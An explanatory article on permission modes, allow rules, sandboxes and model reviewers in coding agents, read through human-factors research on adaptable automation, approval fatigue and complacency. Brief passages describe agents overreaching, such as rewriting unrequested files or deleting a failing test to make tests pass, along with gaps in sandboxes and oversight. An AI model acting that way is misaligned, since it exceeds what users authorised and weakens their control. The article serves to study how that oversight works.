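# Permission Modes and Approval Prompts in Coding and Computer-Use Agents as Adaptable Automation

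## What permission modes, permission prompts and adaptable automation are

Permission modes are settings that determine which kinds of action an AI agent may take without first asking its user. They are found in products whose agents write and run code, change files, or operate websites. In a strict mode, the agent stops to ask before almost any action that could change something, while in a loose mode it may finish a whole task without stopping. Users can switch modes while the agent works, often with a keystroke. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, call a system adaptable automation when its user can adjust how much it does on its own, and they studied such systems in aircraft and elsewhere well before coding agents existed.

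### Agents and their actions

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that works directly on a software project. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes Claude Code as a tool that understands a codebase, edits files and runs commands. A computer-use agent works through the screen. It receives screenshots and moves the pointer, clicks and types in a browser or any other program.

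The model in either agent can only produce output such as text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call, to do something like read a file, replace some lines, run a command or click a spot on the screen. The surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. A short task may take dozens of these steps.

The surrounding program receives each request before the action happens, so it can hold the request until the user answers. The program also enforces permissions. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that written instructions to the model affect what it tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows. This scheme fits screen work less well, because one click can do anything from scrolling a page to buying a ticket. Permission for screen work can therefore cover more than a single click. For example, OpenAI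 has its agents ask for approval to access an application or a new website.

### When the agent asks, and what it can reach

A permission prompt is a dialogue in which an agent stops and asks the user to allow or refuse one action. Many prompts also offer "yes, and don't ask again", an option that creates an allow rule, which lets every action matching a pattern run without a prompt. A list of these rules is an allowlist. In Claude Code, a rule for `npm test` covers only that command, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, while a rule for `npm *` covers every command that begins with `npm`. Some patterns match more than they seem to. Anthropic gives the example of a rule for `devbox run *`. `devbox run` starts another command inside a prepared environment, so the rule also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the contents of the current folder.

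Users can also write rules that deny actions. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that force a prompt, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. The permission mode sets the baseline for the session, and the rules make exceptions to it.

A sandbox, by contrast, enforces limits on which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Suppose the user allows a short command to run a project's tests, and a bug in the script it starts deletes files elsewhere on the disk. The permission settings can't prevent this, because the user has already approved the command. A sandbox that confines writing to the project folder stops the deletion, because the operating system enforces the limit on the running process. Commands often have effects that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle file systems, points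 out that a user who approves the routine-looking `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever code that script contains.

The mode determines when the agent asks, and the sandbox determines what it can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* treats the two as separate controls that work together, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how they can be combined. A user can tell Codex never to ask and restrict it to reading files, or tell it never to ask and remove the sandbox, in which case nothing in Codex limits which files or addresses its commands reach. Sandboxes can also leave gaps. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, meaning commands typed to the operating system, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that by default those commands can still read credential files anywhere on the computer.

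Bypass mode runs almost every action without a prompt or review. Users often call it "YOLO mode", and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake can destroy little of value. A model reviewer is a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code's reviewer skips file reads and most edits inside the project folder, and the Codex reviewer reviews only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person.

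### One task under four modes

In a small example job, the agent reads some files, edits two of them, runs the tests, installs a package from the internet and pushes the result (uploads it to the shared copy of the code). The user has no allow rules and no sandbox, and answers every prompt with a one-time yes. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the number of prompts is as follows.

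| Step | Plan only | Ask before acting | Automatic edits | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files | runs | runs | runs | runs |
| Edit the first file | waits for the plan | prompt | runs | runs |
| Edit the second file | waits for the plan | prompt | runs | runs |
| Run the tests | waits for the plan | prompt | prompt | runs |
| Install the package | waits for the plan | prompt | prompt | runs |
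| Push | waits for the plan | prompt | prompt | runs |
| Permission prompts | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Plan-only and bypass both produce zero prompts, the first because the agent changes nothing and the second because it makes its changes without asking. A prompt count alone therefore tells little about how much control the user keeps. The zero for plan-only also leaves out the question the agent asks at the end of planning, which is whether to go ahead. The user's answer moves the session into another mode. If the user approves each action individually from then on, there are six stops in all; with automatic edits, there are four. Running the tests during planning may add one more prompt.

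Rules, sandboxes and reviewers change the number of prompts for the same job. The default Codex preset allows edits and commands inside the project folder and asks before network access, so two prompts should remain, one for the package and one for the push. With a model reviewer in Claude Code, the user would normally see no prompts, and the reviewer would check the tests, the package and the push.

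Allow rules can reduce the number of prompts without changing the permission mode. In Claude Code, a "don't ask again" answer lasts permanently in that project for a shell command, but only until the session ends for file edits. A user who gives that answer wherever the prompt offers it would see up to four prompts on the first day, since one answer covers both edits. If the user repeated the job with the same commands the next day, only the prompt for file edits would appear. The status bar would show the same ask-before-acting mode on both days.

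None of these counts concerns whether the user wanted the action. Under automatic edits, an agent might change the two files it should and then rewrite a third that nobody mentioned. No prompt appears, because the mode permits that kind of edit in that location. This is overreach, an action by the agent that goes beyond what the user asked for. Software practitioners in the study *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) described agents doing this while staying inside the workspace the practitioners had opened to them.

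### Static, adaptable and adaptive automation

Level of automation is the older term for what changes across the columns of the table. It is how much of a task the machine does and how much say the human keeps, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. *What to Automate* (2013) defines it as a division of control between human and automation, with more automated control at higher levels. The paper distinguishes level from type, which is the part of human information processing that the machine supports, such as perceiving or deciding.

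In static automation, the designers fix the level of automation. In an ordinary lift, for example, passengers choose the floor and the machine controls the motor, brakes and doors. Passengers cannot take over the braking or let the machine choose the floor.

In adaptable automation, the human operator changes the level of automation during the work. *What to Automate* gives the example of an aircraft autopilot, which pilots can adjust at any time. A pilot can fly by hand, let the autopilot hold the altitude, or let it follow the whole route.

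Adaptive automation changes its own level in response to an event, a drop in the operator's measured performance, or a physiological signal of overload. For example, a car that brakes when its driver fails to react to an obstacle takes over part of the driving for a second or two without being asked. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), who sorted adaptive systems by what they change and what triggers the change, note that such systems often act without explicit instruction from their users. Some older texts use "adaptive automation" for both adaptive and adaptable automation, but the two differ in who has the authority to make the change.

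By this test, switching permission modes is adaptable automation. The user can switch in the middle of a session, which immediately changes how much the agent does unsupervised. The authority also stays with the user. In Claude Code, asking the model in chat to change the mode does not work, and the user has to use the product's own control. Anthropic describes its modes as different trade-offs between convenience and oversight and does not use human-factors vocabulary, so the classification depends on how well the definition fits. It fits well, with the qualification that a permission mode sets separate levels for reading, editing and running commands, and allow rules divide the work more finely still. This is close to what human-factors researchers call delegation, in which the operator gives the machine a goal and specifies limits and methods in as much detail as they want, instead of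 picking one overall level.

### Where the label fits loosely

Adaptable automation assumes that an operator adjusts the level of automation to the work at hand. Allow rules that outlast the session weaken that connection. If a developer saves a rule allowing `git push` while building a prototype alone, the rule still applies a year later, when a push to the same project updates a service with paying customers. Michael and Roesner examined permission interfaces and enforcement in 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents and found, among other things, that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) takes this finding as a starting point. The person using the agent may not have chosen the rule. Claude Code lets teams store permission settings alongside the code and distribute them to every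 developer, and lets administrators disable entire modes.

Modes in which a model reviewer decides also fit the label "adaptable" imperfectly. The user picks the mode, which is adaptable, but within it the reviewer decides whether each action may proceed, and the system sometimes brings the user back in. According to Anthropic, Claude Code pauses its automatic mode and resumes asking the user for approval when the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. Because the system makes this change of level itself in response to events, it is adaptive automation inside an adaptable product. Anthropic has also made the automatic mode the default for new interactive sessions, so many users will work at a level they never actively chose.

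### Approval fatigue and drift toward blanket approval

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention to permission prompts as the prompts accumulate. Drift toward blanket approval is a gradual change in settings from case-by-case approval to broad allow rules, automatic approval or bypass mode. People tend to discuss these separate changes together, and each can affect the other.

Fatigue and drift can each occur alone. A developer who clicks "yes" two hundred times a week without reading, and never saves a rule, shows heavy fatigue and no drift. Another developer reads every prompt carefully and saves a rule for each command they judge harmless, but still drifts a long way, because after some months the allowlist covers most of what the agent does.

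Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It* described a fatigue that made them less careful with prompts they had seen before, and they sometimes skipped the review when short of time. The paper suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If so, a product that treats a run of approvals as a sign that the user wants a permanent rule will gradually widen the agent's permissions because of fatigue.

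The number of prompts also affects what users permit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to choose "always allow". Its evidence is a collection of reports, which can show that some users do this but not what share. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that these saved rules reduce the burden on users but silently widen what the agent may do. A drop in prompts therefore demands less of users' attention, but may also mean they have less control if broad rules caused it.

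Detecting drift and fatigue requires different measurements. Drift shows up in stored settings, namely the length and breadth of the allowlist and the mode in which sessions run. Fatigue is harder to detect. Products most easily record the approval rate, the share of permission prompts that users accept, whether or not the actions were safe. A rate of 95 per cent could come from a careful user with a well-behaved agent or from a user who has stopped reading the prompts. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which actions were dangerous and calculating the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a human or model reviewer refuses. The miss rate is the share that the reviewer approves. Ordinary usage records seldom show which actions were dangerous, so researchers usually have to plant dangerous actions themselves to measure the catch rate.

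## Theory: why let the operator set the level of automation

Human-factors researchers argued for letting operators choose the level of automation, even though users can drift toward blanket approval only when they have that choice. A designer could prevent the drift by fixing the level in advance. Most of the researchers were thinking of cockpits and uncrewed aircraft, and they based their argument on an account of what a level of automation measures.

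### What a level measures

Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for decision-making, which *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* summarizes as running from no automation at level 1 to full automation at level 10. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of level 7, where the machine acts on its own but must report its actions to the user. Miller, who designed control interfaces for uncrewed aircraft, noticed that a scale like this describes the relationship between person and machine but not what either is doing.

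*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For example, a coding agent in ask-before-acting mode is highly automated in the first two functions, since it reads and analyses files freely, but less automated in the last, since it can't act until the user agrees.

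The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Designers using it evaluate a design first by its effects on people, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss, and then by matters such as reliability and the consequences of errors. This approach rests on the claim that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can add new demands for coordination. A developer using a coding agent types fewer commands but now has to judge the ones the agent writes.

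### Who should change the level

If a designer uses this model to pick one good level of automation and fix it, the operator may be left mainly monitoring for failures. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* reports that studies of static automation found performance degrades rapidly in that role, and that researchers introduced adaptive automation so that operators would do small manual tasks from time to time.

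Given that the level of automation should vary, the next question is who should vary it. *What to Automate* cites Oppermann (1994) and Scerbo (2001) for adaptable automation, in which the operator changes the level. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman claimed that this approach improves situation awareness, workload balance and overall performance. Awareness might improve because an operator who changes the level knows that it has changed. The operator may also know things that no sensor detects. For example, a developer may know that a demonstration starts in ten minutes, or that the folder the agent is editing holds the only copy of something.

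A large advantage of adaptive automation is that switching levels takes none of the operator's attention. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that adaptive automation reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance. It also found risks when switching was opaque or badly timed, including lost trust and weaker skill retention. The evidence therefore supports changing the level of automation, but it doesn't by itself show that the operator should be the one to change it.

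### Delegation instead of a dial

Miller bases his account of control on how managers delegate to people, handing over some decisions and keeping the rest. In his account, a machine has more automation when it can take on a more abstract task, has more authority, or controls more resources. An assistant takes on a more abstract task when it accepts "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" without needing the airline, hotel and car spelled out. It has more authority when it no longer submits each decision for approval, and it controls more resources when it may spend $5,000 without asking instead of $100.

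The three map fairly well onto agents. The user's request sets how abstract the task is, the permission mode sets authority, and the sandbox limits resources. Miller further split authority into seven levels. The matches in the right-hand column below are approximate.

| Authority | What the subordinate may do | Rough match in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting | Bypass mode with nobody reading the output |
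| Inform | Act and report, with no chance for the supervisor to intervene | An unattended run that ends in a summary |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in | Automatic edits while the user watches |
| Approval | Plan, wait for a yes, then act | A permission prompt |
| Recommend | Suggest, and leave the choice to the supervisor | A proposed command that the user may run in person |
| Monitor | Watch the supervisor work and comment | An agent that reviews the user's own code |
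| None | Nothing | No agent |

A supervisor can assign these levels separately to each part of a job. Miller's example is an uncrewed aircraft sent to photograph a target. The automation might need approval to launch the aircraft, have full authority over the flight to the target, only recommend how to take the photograph, and only report on the final stage. A single setting for the whole mission would force the same level on all four parts.

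The job in the earlier table of permission modes shows the same problem. If the user wants to check only the push, no mode in that table prompts for that alone. The user can get that single prompt by combining automatic edits with allow rules for the tests and the package. To account for this kind of delegation by task, Miller and Parasuraman redefined a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorizations attached to tasks.

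Dividing authority this finely works only if person and machine divide the job in the same way. Miller and Parasuraman therefore required a shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that both sides use, which they compared to a sports team's playbook. When a coach calls a play, the players know most of what it involves and fill in the rest themselves. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype called Playbook for planning missions with several uncrewed aircraft. The operator picks a mission type from a short list and marks four required points on a map, such as the target and the home base. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" and let the software work out the rest, or go on to specify formations, waypoints and particular aircraft. As few as five selections could produce a workable plan. The software was supposed to report impossible instructions, such as a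 target beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

Miller also listed five ways to delegate: state a goal, prescribe a plan, name things to avoid, name things to include, or set a general policy on priorities. Each puts a different duty on the subordinate. A subordinate given only a goal should achieve it by any means available, which partly explains overreach. If a user asks an agent to make the tests pass without adding limits, deleting the failing test is one of the available means. A deny rule names something to avoid, but it is enforced more strictly than in Miller's scheme, where the subordinate avoids the forbidden action if possible and reports if it can't.

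Allow rules resemble Miller's policies because people write both well in advance for situations that nobody can fully foresee. But Miller's policies assign values to outcomes, with priorities that can change with the circumstances, whereas an allow rule matches the text of a command regardless of the circumstances.

### What the operator trades

In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) argues that the more authority a supervisor hands over, the more their workload falls, but the less they know about what the machine is doing. In most circumstances, Miller argues, people can't be aware of everything automation does, and why, if it is to save them any mental effort. The machine's competence limits how much work delegation can save, because a supervisor who doubts its ability must give more explicit instructions and watch it more closely.

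For a machine of given competence, the less work the operator does, the more often the machine will surprise them. How many surprises are tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies from job to job, so no fixed setting suits every job. This is probably the best argument for letting the person who knows the stakes choose the level of automation.

### The cost of choosing

The argument so far assumes that choosing a level takes no effort. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, showed that when it does take effort, automation may not be worth using. He compares the problem to multiplying 28 by 34, which a computer does millions of times faster than a person, though nobody writes a program for one multiplication.

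His evidence came from a simulated helicopter that one person flew while typing commands to four other craft. An autopilot was available, but it could reach only 75 per cent of the top speed possible by hand, and it burned more fuel. The designers expected people to fly by hand, engage the autopilot before typing and take back control afterwards. None of the five one-person crews did so. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, one almost never, and two used both autopilot and manual control regardless of whether they were typing. Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds.

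Kirlik then calculated what an operator should do. In his model the autopilot earns 1 point per second. A good pilot flying by hand earns more, say 1.4, but earns nothing while typing with the autopilot off or while engaging it. Typing sessions last 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between them, and disengaging takes one second. If engaging takes 8 seconds, roughly the real figure, a pilot who never uses the autopilot earns 56 points in each 50-second cycle, or 1.12 per second. A pilot who switches it on for every typing session earns 66 points in a 59-second cycle, which is also 1.12 per second. The same formula gives the following results for shorter and longer typing sessions.

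| Length of typing session | Always by hand | Always autopilot | Switch each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 10 seconds | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 60 seconds | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Switching wastes time on the short task but nearly doubles the score on the long one. With 10-second sessions, cutting the engagement time to one second also raises the score for switching to about 1.3.

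Another of the model's results bears on drift. When flying by hand is only 10 per cent better than the autopilot and engaging the autopilot takes more than three seconds, the best policy is to fly by hand until the first interruption, then engage the autopilot and leave it on. Kirlik meant the model to describe what a well-adapted operator would do, and he had to guess some of its inputs, so it can't show why his five crews behaved as they did. It does show that leaving an aid unused, or leaving it on, can be sensible.

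The same calculation applies to permission modes, using invented but plausible times. Suppose each prompt takes the user 10 seconds, judging whether a looser mode is safe takes 20, and switching there and back takes 5. In the small job described earlier, moving from ask-before-acting to automatic edits removes two prompts, so the user spends 25 seconds to save 20. In a job with thirty edits, the same 25 seconds saves 300. A user who then stays in automatic edits also saves time on the next small job, without spending more time on judging or switching. If only time counts, switching once and never switching back is better than deciding carefully for each job, so users would drift toward looser modes even without fatigue. This calculation leaves out the harm that a prompt might have prevented, which the user rarely sees.

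Defenders of delegation can reply that good design reduces the effort of choosing, as Playbook did by packing many decisions into one play. A keystroke that changes the permission mode also helps, but it only makes switching easier. The user still has to work out whether the looser mode is safe for this job, and that took most of the 25 seconds.

### Choosing while busy

People most want to hand work over when they have too much of it. But choosing what to hand over takes attention, which they have little of at those times, so they may choose badly or not at all. Kirlik's model includes a version of this problem, with a penalty for each second that an urgent typing task waits. When that penalty is five times the autopilot's reward per second, switching to the autopilot is worthwhile only if engaging it takes a second or less.

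Operators can often choose the level of automation beforehand, so the premise that they must choose while busy is weak. Miller's prototype was a tool for planning on the ground before a mission, and he was still working on versions for use in flight. The drawback of choosing early is that the user has to guess what the work will involve, and the guess may become outdated, as a saved allow rule does. Alternatively, the system can switch levels itself, but that is adaptive automation, which risks badly timed changes.

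A slow response from the user also does less harm with a coding agent than with most aircraft. An agent that reaches an approval prompt waits, so a busy user loses only time. But the agent does no work while it waits, which gives the user a reason to switch to a more permissive mode in a hurry.

Even an operator who isn't rushed may choose no better than a designer would. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that people who could choose how much explanation the automation gave used the automation no more accurately than people with a fixed setting.

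### Losing track of the mode

The user of a system with several modes has to remember which one is active. A mode error occurs when the user does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats this as a joint failure of user and machine, because it happens only when the user has lost track of the mode and the machine interprets the same input differently in different modes.

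Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that flexibility demands more of the operator, who must know more about how the system works, pick the mode that fits, and keep track of which mode the automation is in and what it is doing. Cockpit automation can change modes by itself and then act for a long time, whereas in early devices such as word processors a mode mattered only when the user typed something. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after a pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier, that input triggered a mode in which the engines went to idle, and the crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

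With permission modes, an agent may work unsupervised for a long time, and Claude Code can leave its automatic mode by itself. Saved rules are harder to notice because the status bar doesn't show them. A user who sees ask-before-acting in the status bar may expect a prompt before a push, even though a colleague's rule already allows it.

Operators who delegate by task, assigning authority to each part of the job in terms that they and the agent share, should understand the settings better than an abstract mode name. But this finer control also gives them more settings to remember. Four subtasks with six usable levels of authority each allow 1,296 arrangements. Operators can therefore more easily forget what they have delegated, unless the display shows what the agent is currently allowed to do.

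### What the theory predicts

The argument and its objections lead to five predictions that experiments or usage records could prove wrong.

1. **Workload.** Operators who set the level themselves will have less work than operators who do everything by hand when tasks are long. The advantage will shrink, and may reverse, as tasks get shorter or choosing takes longer.
2. **Awareness.** Operators who choose a level will know more about what the automation is doing than operators whose system chose the same level for them. Within either group, awareness will fall as the machine gets more authority.
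3. **Monitoring.** Operators who keep part of the work will catch more of the automation's failures than operators who only watch.
4. **Switching.** People will change levels less often than the tasks seem to call for, and many will settle on one level. Making the switch quicker will help only if deciding gets quicker too.
5. **Mode confusion.** Users will make more mistakes about what the machine may do as separate settings multiply, and when the system or another person changes a setting. A display of the permissions in force will reduce these mistakes.

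## Laboratory studies of operators who set their own level

Of the five predictions, experiments most directly support prediction 4, that people will settle on one level and rarely change it. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments in which 154 participants could choose among up to six levels of automation in a computer simulation of a complex work environment. About 95 per cent had a clear favourite, which they used more than half of the time. Most switched rarely, and their changes were usually small.

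### The levels that operators settle on

The pooled experiments come from a series on process control by Sauer, Chavaillaz, Wastell and colleagues. A process-control operator keeps quantities such as temperature and pressure within limits and deals with faults when they occur. The participants strongly preferred levels in the middle of the scale to those near either end.

In one experiment, 40 participants trained for three hours on a simulation with six levels of automation, then worked with it for another two and a half hours. Most chose a level that automated most tasks but left the decisions to them. That level resembles the approval level in Miller's scheme.

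These participants trained with automation that was either fully or 50 per cent reliable, and were tested with automation that was either fully or 60 per cent reliable. Reliability in training made little difference to their later performance. Low reliability during the test reduced their performance and self-confidence. High reliability made them complacent, meaning that they monitored the automation less well because they assumed it was working. Most participants still didn't switch levels often.

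Stress seems to have more influence on the choice. In another of these experiments, 60 people trained for four hours, then worked for four more, partly in noise. One group could change the level freely, one got prompts to consider a change, and one had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harm from noise, partly because people chose high levels of automation. So operators who seldom change the setting may still hand over more work when conditions get harder. But because every group had some choice of level, the experiment can't show whether a fixed high level would have protected people equally well.

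### Trust and self-confidence

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied why operators choose automatic or manual control. In four experiments, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave the work to automatic controllers or do it by hand. They rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Moray, who chaired Lee's doctoral committee, published an article under the same title in 1994.

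In their account, operators tend to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence is higher. An operator who rates trust at 7 out of 10 and self-confidence at 6 will probably leave the controllers on automatic. If a fault then cuts trust to 4, the operator will probably take over. After some months of mostly automatic running, the operator may feel out of practice and rate self-confidence at 3. The operator will then probably go back to automatic control, although the machine is no better than it was just after the fault.

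These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two ways the account allows use of automation to increase. Operators' trust can rise because the machine performs well, or their self-confidence can fall because they no longer do the work. The second would cause drift toward heavier use even if the machine never improved.

Operators in other process-control simulations based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect the overall system's performance. *Trust in automation*, a later review, describes trust as depending on analogy and feeling as well as on past successes and failures.

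The 40-person experiment complicates this account, because an unreliable system lowered people's confidence in themselves. If trust in the automation and self-confidence fall together, the gap between them may hardly change, and the operator has no clear reason to switch levels. This is a guess, but it could help explain why people stayed at their favourite level when the automation worked badly.

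Lee's operators chose who would control the plant, whereas a developer choosing between ask-before-acting and bypass mode chooses who will check the work, since the agent writes the commands in both modes. The relevant self-confidence is therefore the developer's confidence in judging a command. A developer who can't tell what a long shell command does has little reason to insist on approving it. The trust account still applies, but it predicts that people will first stop checking the commands they understand least.

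### What choosing costs

Someone who stays at one level for hours may have found the best one. Experimenters have to compare people who choose their level with people who don't to find out whether they choose well. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues did this in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, using a design that separates the act of choosing from the resulting automation.

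Their participants did several flight-related tasks at once on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a circle on cross hairs, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons, and watched four gauges for faults that the automation had failed to correct. Other displays around these tasks showed values such as oil pressure, which participants had to remember. The automation could take over only the joystick task.

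In one experiment with 40 students, some could press the space bar to automate the joystick task for ten seconds. Each of the others was paired with one of these students and got automation at exactly the same times, but had no control over it. Bailey and colleagues call these paired students a yoked group. Everyone practiced for 20 minutes and then did three 15-minute trials.

A separate experiment, also with 40 students, used adaptive automation. A computer calculated each participant's engagement from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and switched the joystick task between manual and automatic to keep engagement steady. Again, half of the students had no influence on the switching and received someone else's schedule. In both experiments the researchers dropped four students who couldn't do the tasks adequately.

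| Group | Workload (0–100) | Fuel-tank error | Faults caught | Display readings recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own EEG switched the task | 58.6 | 159.8 | 87% | 68% |
| Yoked to the EEG group | 63.3 | 146.3 | 77% | 61% |
| Own button switched the task | 73.5 | 182.8 | 89% | 64% |
| Yoked to the button group | 60.5 | 127.7 | 82% | 71% |

The students with the button reported significantly more workload than their yoked partners and controlled the fuel tanks significantly worse. They also reported more workload than the EEG group. Bailey and colleagues conclude that deciding when to use the automation was in effect an extra task, which took attention from the students' other tasks. The comparison with the EEG group is weaker because it spans two experiments, and students weren't randomly assigned between them. But the three groups without a button reported similar workload, which makes it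 likely that having to choose, rather than something special about the EEG system, explains the difference.

This counts against the idea that letting people choose reduces their work, though it fits the condition in prediction 1, that the advantage shrinks when tasks are short. Each press gave only ten seconds of automation, about as long as the typing sessions in Kirlik's helicopter simulation, where switching to the autopilot had almost no benefit. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer period might have suited people better. A permission mode stays on until somebody changes it, so the result probably applies more to answering many small requests than to choosing a mode once.

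Most students with the button used the automation about 7 per cent of the time, or roughly three of the 45 minutes, pressing it about 19 times. A few used it for as much as 40 per cent. Bailey and colleagues note that Lee and Moray, and Riley, had also found a strong preference for manual control. This seems to conflict with the process-control series, where people preferred the middle of the scale. But Bailey's students could only hand over all of the joystick task or none of it, while the process-control operators could choose intermediate levels and leave one running.

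The students who pressed the button most had the worst joystick control and reported the most workload. The number of switches accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in joystick error. Bailey and colleagues read this as further evidence that invoking the automation distracted people. It could equally mean that students who were struggling turned on the automation more often, and the analysis doesn't rule out either explanation.

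Prediction 2 is that people who choose the level will know more about what the automation is doing. The students with the button recalled 64 per cent of the display readings and their yoked partners 71 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The experiment doesn't support the prediction, but it isn't a good test of it, because remembering the oil pressure is different from knowing what the automation is doing at the moment. In the EEG experiment, students whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency recalled less than others on a borrowed schedule of switches, but about as much as others when their own EEG controlled the switching.

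The drawbacks of choosing a level are less apparent in longer sessions. In the process-control series, 36 people trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in noise. Events in the simulation triggered changes of level for one group, the operator's measured performance triggered them for another, and the third group set the level themselves. The third group managed the system more actively, as one would expect from the argument for adaptable automation, but no group performed clearly better than the others.

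*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) reports results less favourable to choice. Participants looked and listened for targets with the help of automation. Some could choose among four levels of automation, while others were given a preset level and performed better. Participants with less attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention deliberately, preferred higher levels of automation. According to the paper, engineers should not assume that the amount of control operators want matches the amount they need.

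If that preference holds more widely, the people least able to monitor a highly automated system would be the most inclined to choose one. The result shows that a level fixed by someone else can work better than the operator's own choice, but whether it does depends on the task and the preset level.

### Delegating to several robots

Delegation interfaces have done better in experiments, at least up to a point. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had people direct simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an opponent with the same number of robots. Participants used a simple version of Miller's Playbook, which let them call plays or steer robots by hand, marking points for them to travel through.

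In the first of three experiments, in which the opponent switched unpredictably between attacking and defending, the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened missions. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual steering as they saw fit, though they reported slightly more workload. This supports the main claim of the delegation argument, that people gain from choosing how detailed their instructions are, but not the hope that they will also have less to do.

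The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract an instruction could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces were better than the restricted ones with four robots but not with eight. Furukawa, who took part in work on the same robot game, describes the problem in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005) as a trade-off between flexibility in controlling the robots and mental workload.

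A likely explanation is that operators with eight robots no longer had the attention to choose among their options, which was the objection to asking people to choose while busy. The differences may also have disappeared because nobody could play well with eight robots, whatever the interface. If attention is the limit, a richer set of permission settings will help a developer less as the number of coding agents they run at once grows.

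The robot game and Bailey's space bar gave different results, which may be because each choice handed over a different amount of work. Calling a play handed over a whole piece of work, while pressing the space bar handed over ten seconds of work. Under Prediction 1, choosing should help in the first case but not in the second.

### Watching automation that rarely changes

People who monitor automation tend to miss its failures, and they can start missing them quickly. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on flight tasks like those Bailey later used. Participants did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand while automation monitored the gauges. Each ten-minute block included 16 malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones the automation missed.

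For half of the participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9, and the participant had to find the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. Everyone did four 30-minute sessions.

Participants whose automation varied soon caught more than 80 per cent of the failures. Those whose automation stayed constant caught far fewer, and the gap was significant from the second block onwards. In the last 20 minutes the researchers turned off the gauge automation to imitate a catastrophic failure. The constant group improved but still didn't reach the variable group's level. The researchers' explanation is that people who repeatedly see a device behave the same way form an early, fixed opinion of it and stop looking for evidence against it.

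Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. The design is the same as in the 1992 report, and the two publications may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. An important result not in the 1992 report is that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not reliability changed.

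Prediction 3, that operators who keep part of the work will catch more failures than those who only watch, therefore needs refining. Participants in these experiments kept a good deal of work, but it was separate from the automated task and competed with monitoring it. Manual work doesn't by itself keep a person alert to the automated task. A developer who answers email while an agent runs is in a similar position.

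Having operators do the automated task by hand may help more. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had participants watch an automated engine-status display during three 30-minute sessions while they did tracking and fuel management by hand. In the middle of the second session, one group had to do the engine-status task manually for ten minutes. In a second group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard had to do this. For the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

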